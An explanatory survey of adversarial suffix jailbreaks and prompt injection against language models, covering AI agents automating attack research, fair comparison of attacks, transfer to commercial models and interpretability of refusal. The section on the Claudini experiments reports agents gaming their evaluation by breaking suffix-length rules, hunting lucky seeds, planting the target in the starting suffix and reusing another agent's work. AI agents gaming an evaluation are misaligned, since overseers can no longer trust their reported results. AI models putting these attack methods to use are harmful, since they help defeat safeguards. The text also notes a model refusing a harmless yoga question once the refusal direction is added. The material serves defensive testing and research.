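*Claudini* describes experiments in which AI agents wrote new search algorithms but did not write suffixes themselves. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, received code and results for 33 earlier attack methods and a program that scored new ones under a fixed compute budget. An agent would read the earlier results, write a new method, test it and use the outcome to plan the next one, repeating this about a hundred times without human help.

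One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages safe or unsafe. The attack had to make the model skip its reasoning and label a harmful message safe. A successful attack therefore got a message past a filter, but did not make a chatbot give harmful information. The agents developed their methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested those methods on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Every method could use 30 suffix tokens and the same amount of compute.

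The best earlier method succeeded on 48% of the requests. It shares the name I-GCG with Jia and colleagues' method, but it is a different method that changes how the gradient passes back through the model. The best methods from two independent agent runs reached 75% and 80%. With 40 requests, the 95% intervals are about 33–63% for the earlier method and 65–90% for the better agent method, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, an appendix lists a success rate of only 40% for the 75% method, so the 80% result is more reliable.

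In another experiment, the agents developed methods for making three small open models write sequences of ten random tokens. The researchers then used these methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The attack had to make the model write one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. On 50 instructions, the agents' best methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. An attacker who can only submit text might succeed less often, because the search chose tokens directly and some of its suffixes may split into different tokens when typed as text.

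Most of the progress came from combining known ideas and adjusting settings. The 75% method combined momentum with the direction-based choice of tokens from *TAO-Attack*, and raised the momentum weight from 0.4 to 0.908. The 80% method combined multi-token updates with repeated restarts from altered copies of the best suffix. In the random-token experiment, Claude and another model, Kimi K2.6, independently combined ADC with the gradient change from the other I-GCG. The few new ideas were mostly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. Access to earlier methods made a large difference, as Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 with the full collection but only 2.12 when it began with just GCG and internet access.

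The agents also gamed the evaluation. After about 95 versions in one run against the safeguard model, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds and started each search from the best suffix from the previous one. The loss on the training request fell to 0.028, but the methods did not improve on held-out requests. GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the random target, so it put the target into the starting suffix. This gave a very low loss without improving the search, and the method did worse than the tuned earlier methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B. In another run, GPT-5.5 found Claude's work on the same computers and tried to build on it. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

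A run used five data-centre graphics cards, and the agent subscriptions cost between $20 and $200. The researchers consider their results a lower limit on what such agents can do, and they want automated attack research to become a minimum standard for testing defences.

### Comparing searches fairly

Two searches with the same number of steps can use very different amounts of compute. *Claudini* counts arithmetic operations, and a backward pass takes about twice as many as a forward pass. If a forward pass takes 2 units, one GCG step uses 6 for the gradient and 1,024 for the 512 evaluations. An ADC step with 16 parallel mixtures needs a forward and a backward pass for each, or 96 units. ADC can take almost 11 steps with the compute of one GCG step, so comparing them at 500 steps each would put ADC at a disadvantage.

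In their comparison of ECHO with GCG, Wu and colleagues report that GCG took 126 seconds per request on Llama 2, but a full run took Li and colleagues 49 minutes. The graphics cards differed, but a gap of more than 20 times suggests that Wu and colleagues ran a much smaller GCG search. ECHO's advantage over GCG is therefore less certain than the effect of changing the score within ECHO's own search.

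Earlier methods also need tuning. In the random-token experiment, the researchers used an automatic tuner called Optuna to try 100 settings for each of 25 earlier methods on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. They then measured the average loss on new targets across five models:

| Method | Original settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| Momentum | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| Multi-token updates | 3.88 | 3.20 |
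| TAO-Attack | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |

Tuned GCG did as well as TAO-Attack did with its original settings, so comparing TAO-Attack only with untuned GCG could make better settings look like a better algorithm. Tuning made ADC better on Qwen but much worse on Llama 2, so testers need to check tuned settings on other models. The two agent-written methods that tied for first place averaged 1.85, but one of them had a higher loss on Llama 2 than untuned GCG.

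These losses measure only how well a method can force a chosen output. The researchers removed parts designed for jailbreaking, such as judges and special treatment of the first word, so a method that ranks low here may still be good at jailbreaking. The tested versions of REINFORCE and random search lacked much of what their designers had relied on.

A fair comparison between attacks also requires suffixes of the same length, since going from 20 to 40 tokens doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 2 in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The task must be the same too. Jia and colleagues report a 100% success rate for I-GCG on Llama 2 when it runs a separate search for each request. When Xiao and colleagues used I-GCG to find one suffix for many requests, its success rate was 29.8%, compared with 43.7% for plain GCG.

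A fair test gives every method the same compute, suffix length and number of tries, and an equal chance to tune its settings. It counts the compute used to train a generator or find a starting suffix, and it keeps the requests used in the final evaluation out of development and tuning. A tester with limited compute could start with tuned GCG and a target prefix chosen for the model, then split that compute among several shorter runs.

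## Trying one suffix on other requests and other models

An attacker would rather reuse a suffix than search for a new one, because searching is slow and the attacker cannot see a closed model's gradients. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) describes universality as transfer within a model, as opposed to between models.

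Suppose a tester optimises one suffix on 25 requests to chatbot A, then also tries it on new requests and on chatbot B:

| | The 25 requests from the search | 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 92% | 80% |
| Chatbot B | 12% | 10% |

Reporting only the 10% on new requests to B would hide that the suffix breaks A on most requests. Another suffix might also score 10% there because it works on the original 25 requests to both chatbots but on little else. The search for the first suffix needs more source models, and the search for the second needs more requests. Each model also needs its own control without a suffix.

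### Pooling requests and models

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues had GCG lower the sum of the losses on several requests:

total loss = loss on request 1 + loss on request 2 + … + loss on request m

Each request has its own target prefix. To make the shortlists, the search adds up the gradients from all the requests, after limiting each to a length of one so that no single request dominates. It then computes the total loss for every swap in the batch and keeps the best. Suppose the soup company's chatbot also guards a sauce recipe, and the search is comparing two swaps:

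| Swap | Loss, soup | Loss, sauce | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

A search on the soup request alone would choose the first swap, which makes the soup target 61% likely but the sauce target only 1% likely. The pooled search chooses the second, which makes them 22% and 18% likely.

The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than using all 25 requests from the start. It also saves computation, because testing 512 swaps on 25 requests takes 12,800 evaluations per step.

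The same sum can include losses from several models. Their gradients can be added directly only if the models share a tokenizer, because each gradient entry has to refer to the same token in every model.

### New requests to the same model

The suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 88% of the 25 requests used in the search and 84% of 100 new ones. On Vicuna-7B, the rates were 100% and 98%. The small gaps suggest that the suffixes hardly depended on the particular requests.

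In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tried such suffixes on other kinds of requests. Despite the title, they found that suffixes that jailbroke a model on 25 AdvBench requests usually worked on new ones too, including requests for hate speech, which the search had not used. The test requests were all about the same length, so the suffixes might work less well after longer ones.

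A suffix does not always need to be optimised on several requests together to work on many. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, ran GCG separately on each of 50 requests and then tested every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, suffixes worked on their own requests 34% of the time, but the best single suffix worked on 88% of the 50 requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

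Part of this gain is luck, because Huang and colleagues chose the best suffix using the same requests on which they measured it. But if all 50 suffixes had a true success rate of 34%, the luckiest would score only about 50%, so some suffixes really are much stronger than others. Repeated runs on one request also gave suffixes of very different strength, and some requests consistently led to better suffixes. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were strongly universal, so a tester who tries only one could easily miss them.

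Ball and colleagues studied this on a larger scale, with 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four open models. Some requests were easy to jailbreak with many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could even fail on the request it was found for and succeed on others. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in success. Also accounting for which request and which suffix were used raised this to between 61% and 79%. In a test set, varied requests and several suffixes therefore matter more than requests that resemble those in the search.

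### The transfer results of 2023

To test whether suffixes transfer to new requests and new models at once, Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests to commercial models.

| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
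|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

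The last row counts a success if any of the four strings worked, so the attacker gets up to four tries, or up to 32 on PaLM-2, where the researchers checked eight answers per string. Even so, single suffixes did far better than the plain request on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The result for Claude 2 is about eight successes out of 388 requests.

Adding Guanaco to the search helped greatly on Claude 1 but not on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but hurt on GPT-4, which more often failed to parse the long string and replied with a request for clarification.

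Longer searches could also make transfer worse. In the run on four models, the loss fell quickly in the first half and then levelled off. Transfer to the commercial models rose in the first half and declined in the second, which suggests that the suffix had overfitted to its source models. The suffix with the lowest loss may therefore be a poor choice for a transfer test. A tester can save suffixes from several stages and choose between them by trying each on a model that is neither a source nor the final target.

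These figures describe services as they were in 2023. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their results before publication and expected the published examples to stop working.

### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the search on the same groups of source models, with three suffixes per group, and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They reused the requests from the search, so a failure could not be due to a new request. They measured the increase in success rate over the plain request, counting any decrease as zero.

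The suffixes transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. All three had been through preference training, by reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation. Suffixes optimised on preference-trained models did not transfer consistently, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

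The preference-trained models were also hard to break with suffixes optimised directly on them. Three suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B raised the attack success rate by an average of only four points. Models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers were much easier to break. One was a copy of the base Llama 2 trained partly on the chat version's answers. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests without a suffix across five test sets, but a search quickly found suffixes that broke it. A low attack success rate without a suffix is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist suffixes.

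Several features of the experiment could make the models look too robust. Each search stopped after at most 24 hours, and many runs on preference-trained models had not found a working suffix by then. Answers ended after 64 tokens, perhaps before any harmful detail. Llama Guard, the judge, missed 61% of jailbreaks in the comparison by Chao and colleagues. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes for these models, not that none exist.

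### Stronger attacks on the same models

Stronger attacks contradict the finding that preference-trained models are hard to break directly. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports breaking the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and Gemma-7B on all 50 test requests. The attack's handwritten prompt never worked alone on Llama 2. Adding a suffix found by random search raised the success rate on the 7B version to 50%, and starting each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. The prompt therefore needed the suffix on Llama 2, but these results do not show that the suffix would work without the prompt.

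Huang and colleagues' best GCG suffix reached 88% on Llama 2 with no handwritten prompt. They used the same basic search as Meade and colleagues but could choose from 50 suffixes instead of three. The earlier failures probably had more to do with too few runs and too little time than with real robustness.

The finding that transfer is inconsistent has held up better. Huang and colleagues developed IRIS, which adds a term to the search objective to weaken the model's internal refusal signal. Combined with GCG and optimised on Llama 3, it succeeded on 58% of requests to Llama 3, 82% to Vicuna and 90% to each of two versions of Mistral, but only 8% to Llama 2.

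They then tested single suffixes from Llama 3 on new requests to commercial models. The table includes AutoDAN, a genetic search that recombines pieces of readable text.

| Search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

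A tester who had tried only GCG would have concluded that transferred suffixes almost never work on GPT-4o. The abstract's 76% for GPT-4o comes from readable text, so the highest figure for a meaningless suffix in this test is 22%.

Transfer can also change sharply between versions of one model. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports trying prompts and suffixes from GPT-4 on Claude. They worked on every request to Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% of requests to Claude 3 Haiku and 96% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. These attacks included the handwritten prompt and repeated tries, so it is unclear how much the suffix contributed to the successes.

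### Results from 2026

*Snare* compares suffixes from three open models, using an attack designed to improve transfer:

| Source model | Success on the source | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89% | 22% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Vicuna-13B | 81% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

The suffixes made for Vicuna worked well on Vicuna and 48% of the time on Yi-1.5-9B, another open model, but hardly ever on the three commercial models. They worked 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, far below the 2023 results, though the two studies used different attacks and judges, and OpenAI had updated the model between them.

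*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested prompt injection instead of jailbreaking, on newer targets. An AI agent did ordinary tasks, such as reading email, in a simulated office, and the attack hid an instruction in the text the agent read. GCG used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to optimise 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the instruction, for instance by sending an email.

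The table gives results for 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's instruction. A single-task attack is optimised for one combination, and a universal attack for 18 at once.

| Target | Single-task attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
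| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Success rates on the other Qwen models ranged from about 22% to 36%, while very little transferred to other companies' models. Hofer and colleagues included only attacks that had worked at least once on the source model, so attacks that never worked there can't explain the low rates. But some of the successes on the other Qwen models may be due to the plain instruction, which succeeded about a quarter of the time in one of the four simulated settings on Qwen3-4B.

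The search was also fairly weak. On the full set of 80 combinations, GCG succeeded only about 24% of the time on its own source model, and a version that chose tokens at random did about as well in two of the settings. Suffixes from a stronger search might transfer better.

These rates can't be used as estimates of jailbreak rates, and there is less evidence on whether jailbreaks transfer to recent models. Wu and colleagues developed reworded prompts on an open model. These prompts worked on 10% of requests to GPT-5.4, but they contained no suffix. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, so the results for them may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

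### Why some suffixes transfer

Zou and colleagues suggested that transfer to GPT-3.5 was so high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, can make the two behave alike. This would explain why GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable than GPT-4 or Claude 2, but not the 66% on PaLM-2. Their other suggestion, that models trained on similar text share weaknesses, may fit that result better. Testing it properly would require training models that differ only in their data, which none of these studies did.

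Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested distillation directly. They first measured how similarly 20 open models represent harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly, then compared the lists from two models. If the two lists typically share 60 prompts, together they contain 140 different prompts, and the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. Across 33 types of jailbreak, transfer was never weak between the most similar pairs of models, but it varied widely between less similar pairs.

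They then trained source models on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In one case, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Suffixes that GCG found on the retrained models transferred better to the target than those it found on the original models. An attacker could therefore prepare a better source model without sending the target any harmful requests. But the comparison was with the original source model, so some of the improvement might come from the extra training itself.

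Suffixes found on a distilled imitation of a model may still fail on the original. Meade and colleagues included their imitation of Llama 2 among 21 groups of source models, and even the best group produced almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The imitation had the same architecture and base model as the target and had learned from its answers. In *Snare*, suffixes that worked on a model failed completely on a copy with a small set of extra weights trained to resist suffixes. Further training without that aim might have less effect.

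The strength of the suffix probably explains part of this. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks that worked more consistently on the source model were more likely to transfer, especially between similar models. But suffixes that often work on an easily broken model may not transfer to commercial models, as Vicuna's results in *Snare* show. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to break, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than suffixes from Qwen 2.5 did to Llama 3.2. Related architectures may help too, but models in one family usually share training data and a tokenizer, so the Qwen results cannot separate these causes.

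### Low transfer and safety

A low transfer rate shows that a model resists an attacker who has only the suffixes tested. This is useful protection for a closed model, because the attacker must find a better source model or send the target many queries, which the company may notice. But the model may still have suffixes that work on it. Almost nothing transferred to Llama 2 in Meade and colleagues' tests, yet stronger attacks run directly on Llama 2 succeeded on nearly every request.

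Other kinds of attack may work where suffixes do not. The prompts from GPT-4 never worked on Claude 3 Opus, but the same handwritten prompt with a prefilled answer worked on every request. Hofer and colleagues used a language model to write readable injections and refine them directly on GPT-5. These succeeded in only about 5% of attempts, but the universal version succeeded at least once in four runs on 30% of the task combinations.

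The result also depends on how many suffixes the attacker can try. Huang and colleagues jailbroke o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 43% of HarmBench requests with one suffix and on 71% with 50 suffixes. A service may also block suffixes with a separate filter, as Anthropic's chat interface apparently did in 2023, so testing the service does not necessarily measure the model's own resistance.

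A transfer test is most informative when the suffixes come from several source models, including at least one that is hard to jailbreak. The tester should first check that the suffixes work on new requests to the models they came from. If they fail there, their failure on the target is almost no evidence that the target is robust.

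## Finding out why a suffix works

A success rate measures how often a suffix works but not why. Researchers can look for the reason in open models by reading and changing the numbers that a model computes between its input and its answer. They have studied how a suffix changes these numbers, and whether strings that people can't read are meaningless to the model too. The results can help a tester judge whether a defence blocks the cause of a jailbreak or only one of its effects.

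### The refusal direction

For each token in its input, a model computes a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that every layer adds to. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the probabilities of the next token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in the space of these lists has a large influence on whether a chat model refuses. To compute it, they ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group's representations at one layer and one template marker, and subtracted:

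r = average for harmful instructions − average for harmless instructions

Suppose each representation in the soup company's chatbot has only two numbers. Requests for the secret recipe average (4, 3), and ordinary cooking questions average (1, −1). The difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The refusal signal of a new request is how far its representation extends in that direction. For a request at (5, 5), the signal is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose refusal signal is 0.

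Every combination of layer and marker gives a slightly different direction. Arditi and colleagues tested each direction on 64 other instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused refusals when added, with little other change in behaviour. They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information might be dangerous.

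These interventions show that the direction affects refusal, but not what it represents. Arditi and colleagues point out that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" instead. The direction also doesn't account for all refusals. Changing the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat to remove it made the model comply with 79.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default one.

### What one suffix did to the signal

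Arditi and colleagues then tested a single adversarial suffix that worked on many requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions that it normally refused, giving it each one alone, with the suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. At the last marker before the answer, the refusal signal was strong for the plain instructions and stayed strong with the random suffixes, so extra tokens alone did not weaken it. With the adversarial suffix, the signal fell to about its level for harmless instructions.

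Arditi and colleagues traced part of this drop to attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and collects information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal normally drew mainly on the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, most of their weight shifted to the suffix and their contribution to the signal fell, which the researchers call hijacking. They observed the shift without blocking it, so the experiment doesn't prove that the shift caused the jailbreak. It also covers only one suffix on one small model.

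Ball and colleagues found the same pattern with more suffixes and several models. For each model, the three most successful suffixes sharply reduced the refusal signal, while the three least successful barely reduced it. Suffixes that pushed the representation further away from refusal were also more likely to transfer to another model, as were suffixes that changed it more in directions unrelated to refusal. These findings are also correlational, but the last one suggests that the refusal signal is only part of the explanation.

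### Cutting the path from the suffix to the answer

A suffix can affect the answer through attention from the template markers before the answer and from each word of the answer as the model writes it. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks of Gemma-2-2B and blocked attention to the suffix from one group of later tokens at a time. Almost every jailbreak failed when they blocked attention from the markers, but blocking it from the other groups stopped a jailbreak only occasionally.

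The suffixes did more than make the target prefix likely, although the search optimised only for that. The researchers tested whether the cut led to refusals only because it kept the model from opening with "Sure". With the cut in place, they forced the answer to begin with "Sure" or with neutral text such as spaces, and nearly all the attacks still failed. When they prefilled a full compliant opening, the cut still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

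The researchers also ran the reverse experiment. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request, then copied what the markers had collected through attention from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Extending the copying to the first few tokens of the answer helped only slightly more. This is good evidence that the effect passes through the markers, but weaker evidence about the suffix itself, because the copied information also included whatever the markers had taken from the request.

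### Measuring the hijacking

To measure how far a suffix takes over, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last marker into the contributions of different parts of the prompt. The share of one part, which they call its dominance, is

dominance = (contribution · total) / (total · total)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the total output in the toy chatbot is (4, 3) with either of two suffixes, and only the request and the suffix contribute to it:

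| Suffix | Contribution of request | Contribution of suffix | Dominance of request | Dominance of suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (3, 3) | (1, 0) | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial | (0, 1) | (4, 2) | 0.12 | 0.88 |

On Gemma-2-2B, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind of suffix tested, including random strings, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten commands to cooperate with the request. Strong hijacking therefore depends on which text follows the request, and handwritten jailbreaks do not typically produce it.

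Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be stronger hijackers. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and the share of requests broken was 0.55 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62) at the layer where the link was strongest. The link remained when the researchers looked only at attempts the model had refused, so hijacking is not just a by-product of a successful attack. But the correlation is moderate, so some strong hijackers may work on few requests.

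Ben-Tov and colleagues then both increased and reduced hijacking. To increase it, they added a term to GCG's objective that rewards attention from the markers to the suffix. The search still used one request per suffix and took no extra compute. To reduce it, they ranked the contributions from the user's text to the markers by attention weight and shrank the top 1% to a tenth of their size. They didn't need to know where the suffix begins to do this.

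| Model | Requests broken per suffix, GCG | Requests broken per suffix, with attention term | Attack success, ordinary model | Attack success, hijacking suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The attention term multiplied universality by about 4.5 on Llama, which the paper rounds to five, and nearly doubled it on Gemma. The gain on Qwen is small enough to be chance. Starting GCG from a handwritten jailbreak gave mostly similar gains without the attention term, and those searches also began with stronger hijacking.

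Suppression reduced the jailbreaks' success rate by more than half on all three models and lowered scores on two tests of general ability by at most 2.2 points. This result and the cutting experiment are together the best evidence that GCG suffixes depend on hijacking. They are not yet good evidence that suppression would work as a defence, because the jailbreaks came from searches on the ordinary models. A search run against a model with suppression might find suffixes that spread their influence over more tokens.

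Other strings may work differently. The repeated end markers described earlier shifted a model's representations even though they received little attention, at least in the one attention head the researchers examined. All three models here are also small. Only the developer of a closed model could run such experiments on it.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A weaker refusal signal could mean either that the model no longer represents the request as harmful or that it still does but no longer refuses. Arditi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness, which would fit the second possibility.

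Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harm from refusal in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a representation as the sum of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to a recognisable subject, such as violence or drugs. The researchers used seven categories of harmful request to look for features that promote refusal in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They classed the features that mattered in every category as refusal features, and those that mattered in only some as harm features.

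Pushing the harm features below zero reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama. Doing the same to random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%, even though the random set was 100 times larger. Representing a request as harmful therefore helps trigger refusal in these models.

The researchers then took jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request by rewording it, and compared each with a blunt version of the same request. The figures show how much lower the activity was in the disguised version:

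| Features | Gemma, successful jailbreaks | Gemma, failed jailbreaks | Llama, successful jailbreaks | Llama, failed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 73% | 18% | 40% | 10% |
| Harm | 49% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

On Llama, successful jailbreaks greatly weakened the refusal features but left the harm features nearly intact, so the model apparently still represented the request as harmful. On Gemma, they weakened both kinds of feature. Suffixes may therefore work for different reasons on different models.

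The evidence for suffixes is thinner. Yeo and colleagues could not get GCG to work on either model, so they used readable suffixes containing words such as "fictional" or "satirical". These reduced the refusal features by 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama. In one example on Gemma, most of the drop came as soon as the word "fictional" appeared. A reader can guess why that word might help, but not why a gibberish suffix would. Ben-Tov and colleagues found working GCG suffixes for both models, so someone could repeat the measurement with gibberish.

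### Searching for a suffix that lowers the refusal signal

In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) tested whether a weak refusal signal is enough to jailbreak Llama-2-7B-Chat. They kept GCG's search but replaced its loss, which is based on a target prefix, with the square of the refusal signal. One version measured the signal at a single layer and position, and another averaged it over all layers and positions. Each search ran for 200 steps and produced one suffix, which they tested on new harmful requests.

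| Method | Answers without a refusal phrase | Answers harmful according to the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| GCG with the usual target | 76% | 0% |
| Signal at one layer and position | 84% | 4% |
| Signal at all layers and positions | 91% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed from the model | 98% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues conclude from the middle column that targeting the signal everywhere works best and that refusal may be spread across the model. The last column doesn't support that ranking, since the suffixes produced almost no harmful answers. The phrase rule is a poor measure here because it counts 39% of the answers to plain requests as jailbreaks. In another of their experiments, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 100% by this rule after the attack had made it incoherent.

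Removing the direction inside the model did lead to many harmful answers. The suffixes may have weakened the signal too little, or disturbed the model so much that it could neither refuse nor give useful help. The searches were probably also too short. Ordinary GCG produced no harmful answers here either, although the longer runs described earlier jailbroke Llama 2 on most requests.

The refusal signal seems more useful as an addition to the target prefix than as a replacement for it. IRIS, described earlier, combines the two, and its suffixes transferred much better than those of GCG alone. A tester who reads a model's internal signals should still judge its answers, because a jailbreak can fail even when the refusal signal is low.

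### Three senses of "meaningless"

People call these suffixes meaningless in at least three senses. A string can make no sense to a human reader, it can be very improbable under the model, or it can have no effect on the model's representations. Adversarial suffixes can be meaningless in some of these senses but not others.

The strings that GCG finds are mostly meaningless to a reader, although some contain hints about the text they are meant to produce. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to find 20-token prompts that make a model write a chosen sentence, with no other text in the user's message. The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news titles, company emails and AdvBench, and the models were the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the sentences themselves.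 A reader might therefore guess the source of a target, but could not work out the sentence. On average, about two of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, but prompts with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful.

The strings are also highly improbable under the model. For Llama-2-7B, the gibberish prompts had an average perplexity of 11.7, compared with 11.6 for random tokens and 4.1 for natural prompts, apparently on a logarithmic scale. They were not completely random, since knowing one token made the next slightly easier to predict than in random strings, though much harder than in natural text. Filters that reject improbable text depend on the difference in perplexity between adversarial suffixes and natural text. High perplexity is typical of GCG suffixes but not of all adversarial suffixes, since methods such as AdvPrompter favour ordinary language.

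In the third sense, the claim is false for adversarial suffixes that work. The experiments above show that these suffixes change both the refusal signal and the model's attention. *Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also compared a model's final representation of a request plus a suffix with its representation of each part alone. When the suffix was 20 exclamation marks, the combined representation had a correlation of 0.99 with the request's and 0.01 with the suffix's. For GCG suffixes, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.73. By this measure, the exclamation marks were close to meaningless and the GCG suffixes had more influence than the request.

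An effective suffix can still contain tokens that do little. *Mask-GCG* (2025) describes a method that learns which tokens in an adversarial suffix matter. About 83% of the tokens had a high impact, and removing some of the others shortened the suffixes by 7.5% without lowering the success rate. Cherepanova and Zou's prompts were even easier to break, though their test was stricter because the model had to write the exact target sentence. Deleting or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the prompts that had worked, and deleting all the punctuation broke 97%.

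### How models process gibberish

Researchers can also compare gibberish with ordinary text that has the same effect on the model. Melamed and colleagues started with a natural prompt and used GCG to find a gibberish one that made the model continue in nearly the same way. They did this for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and for a small model they had trained on children's stories.

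In both gibberish and natural prompts, removing the most influential token changed the continuation far more than removing any other. This token was often punctuation in the gibberish prompts, and natural prompts also depended heavily on punctuation. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart from a small number of values inside the model. To test whether the model processes gibberish separately, the researchers set those values to zero. In most layers, this disrupted gibberish prompts about as much as natural ones, so the experiment found no set of values on which only gibberish relies.

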